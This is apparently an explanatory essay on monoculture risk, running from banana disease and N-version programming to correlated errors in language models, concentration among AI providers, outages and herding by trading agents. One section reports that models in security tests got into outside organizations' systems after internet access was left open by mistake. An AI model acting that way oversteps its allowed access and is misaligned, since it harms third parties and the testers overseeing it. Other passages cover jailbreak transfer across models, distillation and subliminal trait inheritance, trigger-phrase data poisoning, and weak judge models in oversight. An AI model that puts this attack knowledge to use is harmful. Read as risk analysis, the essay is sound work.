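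The separate origin shows that TR4 is not an altered race 1, but it doesn't show when TR4 became able to kill Cavendish. Ma and colleagues suggest that sexual reproduction may have occurred shortly before the recent spread, so some of TR4's virulence could be fairly new. Even so, its lineage probably existed in Southeast Asia long before it reached the Latin American plantations, which gave it an enormous area of susceptible plants.

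Decades of healthy Cavendish on infested soil gave the fruit companies good evidence of resistance to race 1 but almost none about TR4, which hadn't arrived. A new monoculture can therefore have a long safety record that reflects only which pathogens it has been exposed to. Quarantine can extend that record, but a single failure makes defense much harder because TR4, like race 1, persists in the soil for decades. According to Bragard and colleagues, TR4 also attacks more kinds of banana than the other forms do.

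### Do software attackers follow market share?

A human attacker can compare targets before choosing one. Suppose there are 100 million computers, an attacker can break into 1% of those running the system he targets, and each is worth $1 to him. His tool costs $50,000 to develop. His expected profit from a system with market share s is then

$1,000,000 × s − $50,000.

Suppose an attacker would make a profit of $850,000 from a system with 90% of the market and $30,000 from one with 8%, but would lose $10,000 on one with 4%. If he has time for only one tool, he will attack the biggest system, and users of the 8% system may think theirs is more secure. But once 12 attackers share the victims on the biggest system equally, each makes only $25,000, and one of them would make more by moving to the 8% system. Attackers target the most popular system first, but a less popular one is safe only while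 attacking it costs more than it brings in.

*Vulnerability Abundance (2026)* calculates the risk from a flaw by multiplying how common that type of flaw is, the software's market share, and the probability that someone exploits the flaw. If attackers also prefer popular software, that probability rises with market share, so doubling a product's share more than doubles the risk. The formula measures the risk to computers as a whole. A flaw in a rare product can still be a disaster for its users, as the Witty worm showed.

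Macs offered a rough test. In 2008 the security researcher Adam O'Donnell worked out when it would pay criminals to attack them instead of Windows computers. An article on MacSurfer, a site that collects Apple news, gives his assumptions. Each computer was worth v to the attacker, antivirus software protected the Windows users and stopped 80% of attacks, and Mac users had none. If f is the share of computers that aren't Macs, the two targets pay equally when

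0.2 × f × v = (1 − f) × v.

This gives f = 5/6, so Macs become the better target once they have about a sixth of the market. *Game Theory, Antivirus Improvements Explain Rise In Mac Malware*, by the Slashdot contributor Sparrowvsrevolution, gives O'Donnell's figure as 16%. Large attacks such as the Flashback trojan came when Apple had 11% of the market. O'Donnell said he might have underestimated how effective antivirus software was on Windows. If it stopped about 88% of attacks, his equation would give 11%.

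The early attacks fit the general idea that attackers weigh market share against defenses. But the model is not strong evidence for that idea, because it needed a new assumption after the attacks, and a single number can account for the whole difference. The model also leaves out the cost of tools. According to Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, criminals could buy ready-made Windows malware for hundreds or thousands of dollars, while Mac malware had no real market and attackers had to build their own. Including tool costs would have raised the predicted threshold, which was already too high.

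USENIX, a computing association, reported in 2012 that a large Symantec dataset contained little Mac malware, but also that few Mac users had antivirus software installed. The low count might therefore partly reflect infections that went undetected.

Website software appears to show a stronger pattern. ITPro's *90% of hacked CMS sites in 2018 were powered by WordPress* (2019) reports on 18,302 infected websites examined by the security company Sucuri. WordPress, a popular program for building websites, ran about 90% of the hacked sites that used such programs, but its market share was around 60%. If the sample were representative, a WordPress site would have been six times as likely to be hacked as a site built with a competing program. But Sucuri's customers may have used WordPress more than other site owners did.

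Attackers concentrate on a few flaws. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling (2018)* cites research that searched a historical record of attacks worldwide and found fewer than 20 flaws that attackers had known about before the software's makers could fix them. Two of these flaws accounted for two million attacks, and the others for very few. Exploit kits, which criminals buy to attack many computers automatically, drove millions of attacks with at most ten flaws each, and more recently with three or four. Someone who has paid for a working attack has reason to reuse it. But these figures don't show that attackers chose flaws by market share. How easy a flaw was to exploit, or how slowly users installed patches, could have mattered as much. Code Red, for example, attacked a web server that was less popular than its main rival.

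The evidence indicates that software attackers respond to market share, but also to defenses, costs and the kind of victim they want. A less popular product is therefore not reliably safe, and the most popular product will not necessarily be the worst affected.

### Counting the attacks needed to break many AI models

An attack on one AI model may also work on others, which researchers call transfer, so a model's market share is an incomplete measure of how much an attack can reach. Transfer makes a second model easier to attack, and it can give attackers a reason to study a model with few users if popular models share its weaknesses. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of research on transfer, including attacks that work across several language models trained to refuse harmful requests.

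The usual tests measure either how often attacks break one model or how many models a single attack breaks. A determined attacker can use several attacks, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a measure called systemic adversarial robustness, which is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break at least a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. If no set of attacks can break that share, the measure is defined as 1.

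Suppose a pool has six models and each is vulnerable to some attack. If one attack breaks them all, the pool's systemic robustness is 1/6. If one attack breaks four and another breaks the remaining two, it is 2/6. If every model needs its own attack, it is 6/6. Testing each model separately would give the same result in all three cases, since every model can be broken.

Finding the minimum number of attacks is impractical for large models, so the researchers estimated it. They searched for an attack that broke as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeated the search on the rest. The result is an upper limit, because a better search might find a smaller set of attacks.

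The researchers first tested the measure on small programs that recognize handwritten digits. Pools with more varied designs and training took more attacks to break. The researchers then trained 20 of the varied programs on answers from the same "teacher" program. After that, fewer attacks were enough to break 85% of the pool, although each program on its own was about as robust as before.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is also common among language models. The main experiments used two pools of open models. One had six models, five from the Qwen family and one Llama model, and the other had eight models from five developers. The researchers trained the models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They tested each pool on 100 harmful requests and counted a model as broken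 if an automated judge rated its answer harmful.

| Average number of attacks needed | All of six models | Half of six models | All of eight models | Half of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 3.26 | 1.2 | 5.41 | 2.0 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 3.07 | 1.2 | 4.07 | 1.5 |
| After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 outputs | 1.73 | 1.0 | 3.82 | 1.4 |

The original pools were far from complete monocultures, where one attack would break every model, but they weren't fully diverse either. Breaking half of the six-model pool already took an average of close to one attack. Most of the protection came from the few models that were hardest to break with attacks that also broke the others.

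Both pools became easier to break as a group. In the six-model pool, training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs had barely any effect, and most of the decline came after the training on Claude outputs. In the eight-model pool, training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs accounted for most of the decline. There is no sign that either teacher is generally worse than the other.

This is a preprint from October 2026, and its results come from open models that the researchers had full access to. A criminal attacking a commercial service usually sees only its answers, and the company may block suspicious requests. The paper is inconsistent about whether some of the training data came from Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

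More seriously, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a shared teacher. The researchers compared each pool before and after training, but not with a pool whose models had learned from different teachers. Further training alone may have weakened the models' refusals. The researchers also counted a model as broken if it gave a harmful answer without any attack, and the original models in the six-model pool had no safety training. In a separate test on ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% while systemic robustness fell by 15.0%. This suggests that the models' weaknesses became more alike, but weakening all ten models could also have let the same attack work on more of them.

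If each attack takes the same effort to develop, someone who wanted to break all six models would need about half as much effort after both rounds of training. The reward for a given amount of effort can therefore change even if no model gains or loses users, though the results don't show that real attackers choose their targets by weighing reward against effort.

### Poisoned training data and inherited traits

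Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody deliberately put into the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies were passed on in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the data.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This hidden inheritance is therefore mainly a danger among descendants of the same model, much as Texas cytoplasm passed only through the mother plant. It probably doesn't explain the results for Qwen and Llama models trained on Claude outputs, since their base models differ from Claude's. They could have acquired common weaknesses more directly, by learning to answer in similar ways.

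An attacker might also create a shared weakness by placing harmful text where AI developers will collect it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever their input contained a particular phrase. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it had trained on more than 20 times as much text.

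A larger body of clean text didn't dilute the poison in these experiments, unlike resistant plants, which dilute the spores in a mixed field. If several developers collect the same public web pages, an attacker could use the same few hundred documents to plant a weakness in all of their models, with little more effort than poisoning one. Souly and colleagues didn't test this across companies. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behavior than helping an attacker. Developers also filter their data differently, so a document that gets into one model's training data may not get into another's.

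## Why separately built systems can still fail together

Programmers who work separately from the same instructions can make mistakes that cause their programs to fail on the same inputs. Engineers learned this in the 1980s from a method that relied on separately written programs failing independently. Researchers have since found the same problem in language models from different companies.

### N-version programming

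In N-version programming, several teams working separately each write their own version of a program. The system runs every version on each input and uses the answer that most of them give. Spare copies of one program share its mistakes, and shuffling their memory layouts wouldn't correct a wrong calculation. Its proponents hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

Powell, Arlat and colleagues trace the idea of checking one computation against a different one to the early nineteenth century, when Dionysius Lardner analyzed Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. Engineers began applying it to electronic computers in the 1970s. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used a pair around Gothenburg to control signals, which turned red whenever the programs disagreed.

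Voting works well if the versions fail independently. Three versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 would produce a faulty majority on about three inputs in a million. Some advocates expected this to save money on testing, since no single version would need to be very reliable.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson statistically tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they wouldn't filter the same mistakes out of all of them. Knight and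 Leveson then ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had passed several million tests.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 0.07% of inputs. If versions with these failure rates failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

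The same faults appeared in versions from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Many came from the same mistakes in reasoning. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One version failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 of those inputs too. Experience didn't prevent shared faults either, since the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with others.

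### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA and a leading advocate of the method, rejected the result, as did three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote the critics' arguments in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis dismissed the work as a "casual programming process" with "classroom programmers" and conjectured that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In its own experiment with six versions, his group had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

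Knight and Leveson answered that unrelated faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently. The UCLA group hadn't published the failure data needed to test that. Knight and Leveson's programs had also failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that did report failure rates.

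The best answer to the critics was a larger experiment led by NASA, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It used 20 versions from four universities and a development method close to the one Avizienis recommended. Again the versions did not fail independently, and one of the critics, John Kelly, helped report the result.

Voting among three versions still prevented well over 90% of failures in both experiments. Single versions failed on 0.07% of inputs in the 1986 experiment and 0.6% in NASA's, while systems of three versions failed on about 0.004% and 0.02%. But if the 1986 programs had failed independently, the three-version rate would have been about 0.0001%, more than 30 times lower than the actual rate.

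Both experiments used students and fairly small programs, so the size of the benefit could be quite different in industry. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the later research and found clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single one, but no agreement on how much more. *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* is more favourable, concluding that diverse versions running in parallel are significantly better, especially where failure is costly.

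The uncertainty matters most for systems that must almost never fail. The usual standard for critical aircraft software is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years and too long to test. Testing each version for a shorter time and multiplying the failure rates works only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that experiments can't justify that assumption at this level of reliability either.

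### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how versions can fail together even if their authors have nothing to do with one another. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose version would fail on input x. If two programmers are chosen at random, both of their versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

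(mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two separately built versions of a program failed independently, the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input would be the square of their average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes the versions fail together more often than they would if they failed independently.

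Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each causing half of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two versions fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs, which is a hundred times the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent. The rate is higher because a failure in one version shows that the input is hard, so the other version has an even chance of failing too.

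| Share of versions that fail on a hard input | One version fails | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| 80% | 0.80% | 0.64% | 0.90% |

In every row, two versions fail together a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent, but the benefit of voting varies widely. When a tenth of versions fail on hard inputs, a vote among three prevents most failures. When half fail, it prevents none. When more than half fail, voting does harm because the wrong versions usually outvote the right one.

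Versions drawn from a single pool of programmers can't be expected to fail together less often than independent versions would, since a variance is never negative. Versions from two different pools can, if the inputs that are hard for one group are easy for the other, because a version from each will then rarely fail on the same input. This is a reason to choose different methods deliberately. Knight and Leveson similarly note that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to provide diversity.

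### Language models that make the same mistakes

Cost was always a major objection to N-version programming, but AI has weakened it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models write programs cheaply. If one model writes every version, though, the versions don't have separate origins. Using models from several companies seems better, but those models also make many of the same ordinary mistakes, in addition to any weakness to attack they share.

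*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It compares every pair of models within each of two public collections of multiple-choice results. One, from Stanford, has 71 models and 14,042 questions. The other, from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, has 349 models and 12,032 questions.

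| | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. But accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. In the Stanford data, accuracy mattered more than whether the models came from the same company.

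Part of this agreement may have less worrying explanations. A weak model gets easy questions wrong roughly at random, while a strong one mostly misses questions with a tempting wrong answer, so strong models could agree more without having become more similar. Some of the "wrong" answers may also be right, because a mistake in the answer key makes every well-informed model look wrong in the same way. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds (2024)* found 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine, which could be due to a shared misconception or a faulty key.

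These models are now old, but newer results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The vote did badly partly because the models' errors were correlated and partly because it gave weak models the same weight as strong ones. Similarly, the nine judges that Kohli tested gained almost nothing from voting.

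### Models as judges and as recruiters

Shared errors also distort evaluation when one model grades another. Suppose the judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and a second model gets 40 wrong, including 15 that the judge also gets wrong. The judge marks an answer right if it matches its own, so it wrongly rejects the second model's correct answers on the five questions that only the judge got wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer on five of the 15 shared errors, the judge wrongly accepts those five, and the second model still gets its true score of 60. If they give the same wrong answer on nine, the score rises to 64.

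Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from their own company, and marked down more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with a finer measure. It compares the probabilities that models assign to every possible answer and subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. The study also used models to judge other models' answers, and one judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, marked around 8,700 answers from each of 38 open models. Judges favored models similar to themselves, and more capable models made more similar mistakes. A company that uses one strong model to supervise another may therefore get the least help with the errors that strong models share.

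Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some gap is expected, because firms with good judgment would also agree that some applicants don't fit the job. But this gap is large, and when the models wrongly rank an applicant low, applying to more firms helps much less than it would if the rankings were independent.

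### How much agreement is too much?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that researchers can find a great deal of monoculture or almost none in the same answers. They argue that "too much" agreement is always relative to a baseline for how independent models would behave, and that the analyst has to choose this baseline. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.

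In the worked example, the two versions fail together a hundred times as often as predicted by a baseline that considers only their accuracy. If the baseline also accounts for some inputs being harder than others, it predicts the rate of joint failure exactly. The choice of test inputs matters too. If the test contained only the hard inputs, each version would fail half the time and both would fail together a quarter of the time, which is the rate expected from independent failures under either baseline.

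Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the baseline with a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

Φ(aᵢ × sⱼ + dᵢ).

Here s is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. In the Stanford data, most of the apparent excess disappeared, and some strong positive correlations became slightly negative. The excess also shrank considerably in the Hugging Face data.

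Jo and colleagues prove that for any set of results, some baseline is flexible enough to leave no excess. An extreme baseline would list the models that will get each question right, leaving nothing to explain. Such a baseline would be useless, but no theorem determines how much flexibility to allow short of that extreme.

The choice of models causes a different problem, because the method infers how hard a question is from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions in it just look hard, so monoculture is hardest to detect when it is most complete. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost uncorrelated. Their similarity emerged only as the researchers added other companies' models. The same thing happened with 40 closely related programs that predicted people's incomes.

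For this reason, Jo and colleagues don't conclude that the Stanford models are independent. The models may differ, or the sample may be too uniform to reveal what they share. The Hugging Face results are clearer. Those models fall into two clusters that reflect who built them and what they were built from, rather than which subjects they are good at, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there. They advise researchers to justify their choice of models, questions and baseline, to try several reasonable baselines, and to investigate when the results differ.

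The objection is strong against any single figure for "excess" agreement, but it doesn't show that a second model will catch the first one's errors. An error that both models miss does the same harm whether the question was hard or the models were alike. Anyone relying on a second model needs to know how often the two fail together, and that number doesn't depend on a baseline.

The baseline matters more for choosing a remedy. If a question is hard for any system, switching models won't help, but if it is hard only for models trained in the usual way, a person or a differently built system might get it right. Kohli's results, which cover only one task, somewhat support the second possibility, since difficulty for people explained little of his panel's shortfall.

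### What learning theory says about shared data

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) prove in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that there are limits to how much of the correlation better training can remove when several models learn from the same data. They study the probability that all the models get a particular case wrong, as when every bank rejects the same creditworthy applicant.

Suppose one creditworthy borrower in 10,000 belongs to an unusual group, and the banks share records of 10,000 borrowers. There is a 37% chance that the records include nobody from the group. No method could then learn from the records that these people repay their loans, and ten models trained on them may all reject such an applicant, just as one might. Cutting the chance of missing the group to 1% takes 4.6 times as much data, and cutting it to one in a million takes about 14 times as much. Cohen and colleagues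 prove that in some cases, whatever the learning method and however many models the banks train, pushing the chance of a joint failure below γ requires an amount of data that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ).

The requirement grows only logarithmically, so it is modest where fresh data exist. AI developers who have already collected most of the public web may find fresh data hard to get.

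Other errors come from random choices made during training, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. Training several models on the same data can then help. The proof needs a learning method that is stable, meaning that with the same random choices it gives the same answer on a case even when the data change. Let q be the chance that one model gets the case wrong, and ρ the chance that new data change the answer. For most datasets, the chance that all k models fail is then at most

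(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

With q at 5% and ρ at 1%, five models all fail together at most about once in 3,000 cases, for at least 90% of datasets. But such stable methods need so much data that Cohen and colleagues usually prefer the simpler approach of training each model on a separate share of a larger dataset. Each model may then be less accurate than one trained on all the data, but the models' errors are independent.

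These proofs cover yes-or-no decisions with a known right answer, and Cohen and colleagues leave models that generate text to future work. They do extend the argument to models that companies build by further training a shared base model. For two such models, the result has the same form as Eckhardt and Lee's formula, except that the variation is between possible base models instead of inputs. Suppose one in ten possible base models makes every model built on it fail on a certain case, and the other nine never cause that failure. Five companies with separately trained base models would all fail on that case one time in 100,000. If they all used the same base model, they would all fail one time in ten.

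## Dependence on a few AI providers, and AI agents that act alike

Companies that build on the same base model can share its outages as well as its mistakes. Most customers of the leading AI companies don't have a copy of the model. They send requests over the internet, and the developer or a cloud company runs the model on its own machines. If those machines fail, or the developer switches the model off, every product that uses it can stop working at once.

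### How use is divided among providers

OpenAI had 55% of visits to AI companies' websites in August 2026, Google's Gemini had 26.5% and Anthropic had 9%, according to the technology research firm AIMultiple. Web visits leave out requests sent by other companies' programs, but two other measures give broadly similar shares. The first is a split that Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications, published from its own data. The second, reported by The Decoder, is a survey of how 100 executives at large companies expected spending on models to divide in 2026. It was run by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI.

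| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Equivalent number of equal providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits, August 2026 (AIMultiple) | 55% | 26.5% | 9% | 2.6 |
| AI applications, September 2025 (Langfuse) | 55.3% | 13.1% | 7.3% | 2.6–3.0 |
| Large companies' spending, expected for 2026 (a16z) | 53% | 18% | 18% | 2.8–2.9 |

The last column shows the effective number based on the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, so it assumes that providers fail independently. By all three measures, the market is about as concentrated as one with three equal providers, or slightly fewer. It used to be more concentrated. OpenAI had 71% of web visits in November 2025, which gives an effective number of about 1.9, and OpenAI's share in Langfuse's data was 82.7% in October 2024.

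Use can also become concentrated quickly. The Chinese company Xiaomi's share rose from about 3% in May 2026 to 70% in July on a separate AIMultiple measure of use by developers, which excludes those who supply their own access keys. Lower prices, larger quotas and compatibility with OpenAI's tools probably caused the rise. By contrast, Texas cytoplasm took at least two decades to get into most of the American corn crop. The ease of switching that helps developers leave a failed model also lets them move to a new one before anybody has had time to find its weaknesses.

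Most large companies buy from several providers, but those providers aren't necessarily backups for each other. In a16z's survey, 81% used at least three families of models in testing or production, up from 68% less than a year earlier. According to a16z, this is because the models are good at different things, and a company that uses one model for coding and another for customer service may not have a spare for either. Suppose three providers are each down 1% of the time, independently. A company that can do all its work with any one of them comes to a halt about one millionth of the time, while a company that needs all three has something broken about 3% of the time, compared with 1% if it relied on a single provider.

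### The outages of September 3, 2026

On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed for some users at overlapping times. Grok belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI. The times below come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

| Company | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Resolved | Company's explanation |
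|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI | About 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis data center |
| OpenAI | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m., with more errors later | A routing error |

It would be surprising for all three companies to be down at once by coincidence alone. If each had 25 three-hour outages a year at random times, a given pair would be down together about once every two years, and all three about once every 180 years. Real outages probably cluster in working hours, when customers are busiest and engineers are making changes, so chance overlaps should be more common than this.

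ITPro found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no downtime in their clouds, which had seemed the most likely cause. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were normal.

The Grok and Claude failures may have had a common cause. Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's data centers, and SpaceXAI apologized for the Memphis outage to its "impacted compute partners", which it did not name. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* notes that Anthropic hadn't said whether its own trouble was related. A shared data center is a plausible explanation, given the rental deal and the nearly identical starting times, but nobody has confirmed it. If so, two rival chatbots failed because some of their computers were in the same place.

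ChatGPT's problems are harder to explain. Some people suggested a cascade, in which users who couldn't reach Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since OpenAI's trouble began 80 minutes after Anthropic's. But OpenAI fixed its routing error in 34 minutes, while the other two services were still down, so extra users probably weren't the main cause. They could have contributed to the later errors.

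The disruption also affected products that rely on these companies' models. Cursor, a coding tool, uses models from several companies but still had problems, which it blamed on Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. At Duke University, the notice in Duke OIT's *AI* (2026) covered both ChatGPT and applications that relied on OpenAI's models.

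A business that used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as backups for one another could have found all three impaired for half an hour. Gemini would probably have been a better backup. Some of its users also reported problems, but Google confirmed only a partial fault affecting newly created access keys.

### A suspension by government order

A provider can also become unavailable without a technical fault. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order allowed to keep using them.

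On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organizations. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after 19 days.

This was a common-mode failure triggered by a legal order. It happened faster than most failures in farming could, since no authority could have withdrawn every Gros Michel plant in an evening. The harm was probably limited, because the models were three days old and few customers could have come to depend on them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) also says that the company's other models stayed available. The same order would have been much more disruptive against a model that thousands of companies had used for a year.

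Buying from a second American company gives a foreign customer only partial protection against orders like this, because both suppliers are subject to the same government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### What rival AI services share underneath

Customers can create a shared dependency themselves. A business might install the LiteLLM library to make changing providers easier, but a single poisoned release could then expose its access keys for all its providers. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026.

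AI products also depend on ordinary office software. On November 13, 2026, a worldwide Microsoft 365 outage broke the connection that lets Claude search a user's mail and calendar. Claude also had two wider outages that day. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* notes that Anthropic had not attributed them to the Microsoft outage. The broken connection was a cascading failure, but the timing of the wider outages may have been a coincidence.

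Rival AI companies also hire the same outside testers. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had got into outside organizations' systems during security tests connected with one evaluation company, Irregular. The models were supposed to practice on simulated targets but had internet access by mistake.

At least two of the three cases had the same cause. Irregular called Meta's incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. OpenAI's case looks similar, but the companies' statements don't establish that the same configuration error caused it. OpenAI's separate incident involving Hugging Face had a different cause.

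The AI companies had trained their models separately, but a mistake by one contractor, Irregular, could affect several companies' tests. Such a mistake is particularly awkward for an evaluator, because companies hire it to find dangers before their customers do. The models' behavior mattered too, since a model that recognized a real system and stopped would have done no harm, even with internet access.

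Sharing an evaluator also made it easier to find the other cases. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and that Meta learned of its own from Irregular. All three companies disclosed their cases within a week. With three separate evaluators, one mistake would probably have affected fewer companies, but a discovery at one might not have prompted the others to look.

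### Warnings about trading agents

AI agents that trade for different firms could also cause trouble by acting alike, even if no service fails. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that wide use of the same models and data could make trading and lending more correlated. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models might take similar positions and worsen a period of market stress. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about correlated trading and herding by AI agents.

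Firms that rely on AI may crowd into the same positions, as quant funds had before their losses in August 2007. Those funds had their own researchers, whereas two firms that use the same model may get the same advice without either knowing it.

These warnings describe what could happen, and neither they nor the experiments that follow trace an actual market event to shared AI models. To do that, an investigator would need to know which model each trader used and show that traders with the same model behaved more alike than the rest. Khandani and Lo had no access even to the quant funds' holdings.

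### Experiments with language-model traders

Researchers have therefore put language models into simulated markets, where the experimenter knows an asset's true value. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a type of market where human traders have often produced bubbles and crashes. Some markets contained copies of a single model and others a mixture of models. Prices mostly stayed close to the asset's true value. GPT-3.5 pushed prices up without a clear crash, and Mistral and Grok 2 produced modest rises, but these bubbles were weaker than typical human ones.

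So a market made up entirely of one model can be calm. However, the study used old models, and agreement is harmless when the agreed price is right. The study does not show what happens when a shared model gets the price wrong.

Another experiment tested whether AI agents copy one another. Researchers had first run it with financial professionals. Each trader has private information and can also learn from what earlier traders did. In an information cascade, traders ignore their own information and follow the others, so one early mistake can mislead every later trader. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarizes the results.

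| | Language models | Financial professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their private information | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions in an information cascade | 0–9% | About 20% |

The models herded less than people did. When the researchers told them to maximize profit, some began to follow the crowd when it was profitable, though they still passed up most of those opportunities. They also joined more unprofitable cascades. A firm would presumably give its trading agents a similar instruction, so they might herd more than the table suggests.

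But agents that never copy one another can still trade alike, because they may interpret the same news in the same way. The cascade experiment is good for studying copying but poor at detecting this kind of convergence, because it gives each trader different private information. Two funds that send the same earnings report to the same model have no private information to follow.

More recent evidence is less reassuring. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that leading models made correlated trades that failed to correct mispricing, and that the correlation grew with the models' capability. How well prices converged depended largely on how aggressively each model traded when its estimate differed from the market price.

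A simple example shows why aggressiveness matters. Ten agents know that a share is worth $100, and its price is $90. Each trades enough to close 30% of the gap by itself. If they trade one after another, each responding to the latest price, the price reaches about $99.70. If they all trade at once, they move the price by three times the gap, to $120. In the next round they all sell, and the price falls to $60. In the round after that they all buy, and it rises to $180.

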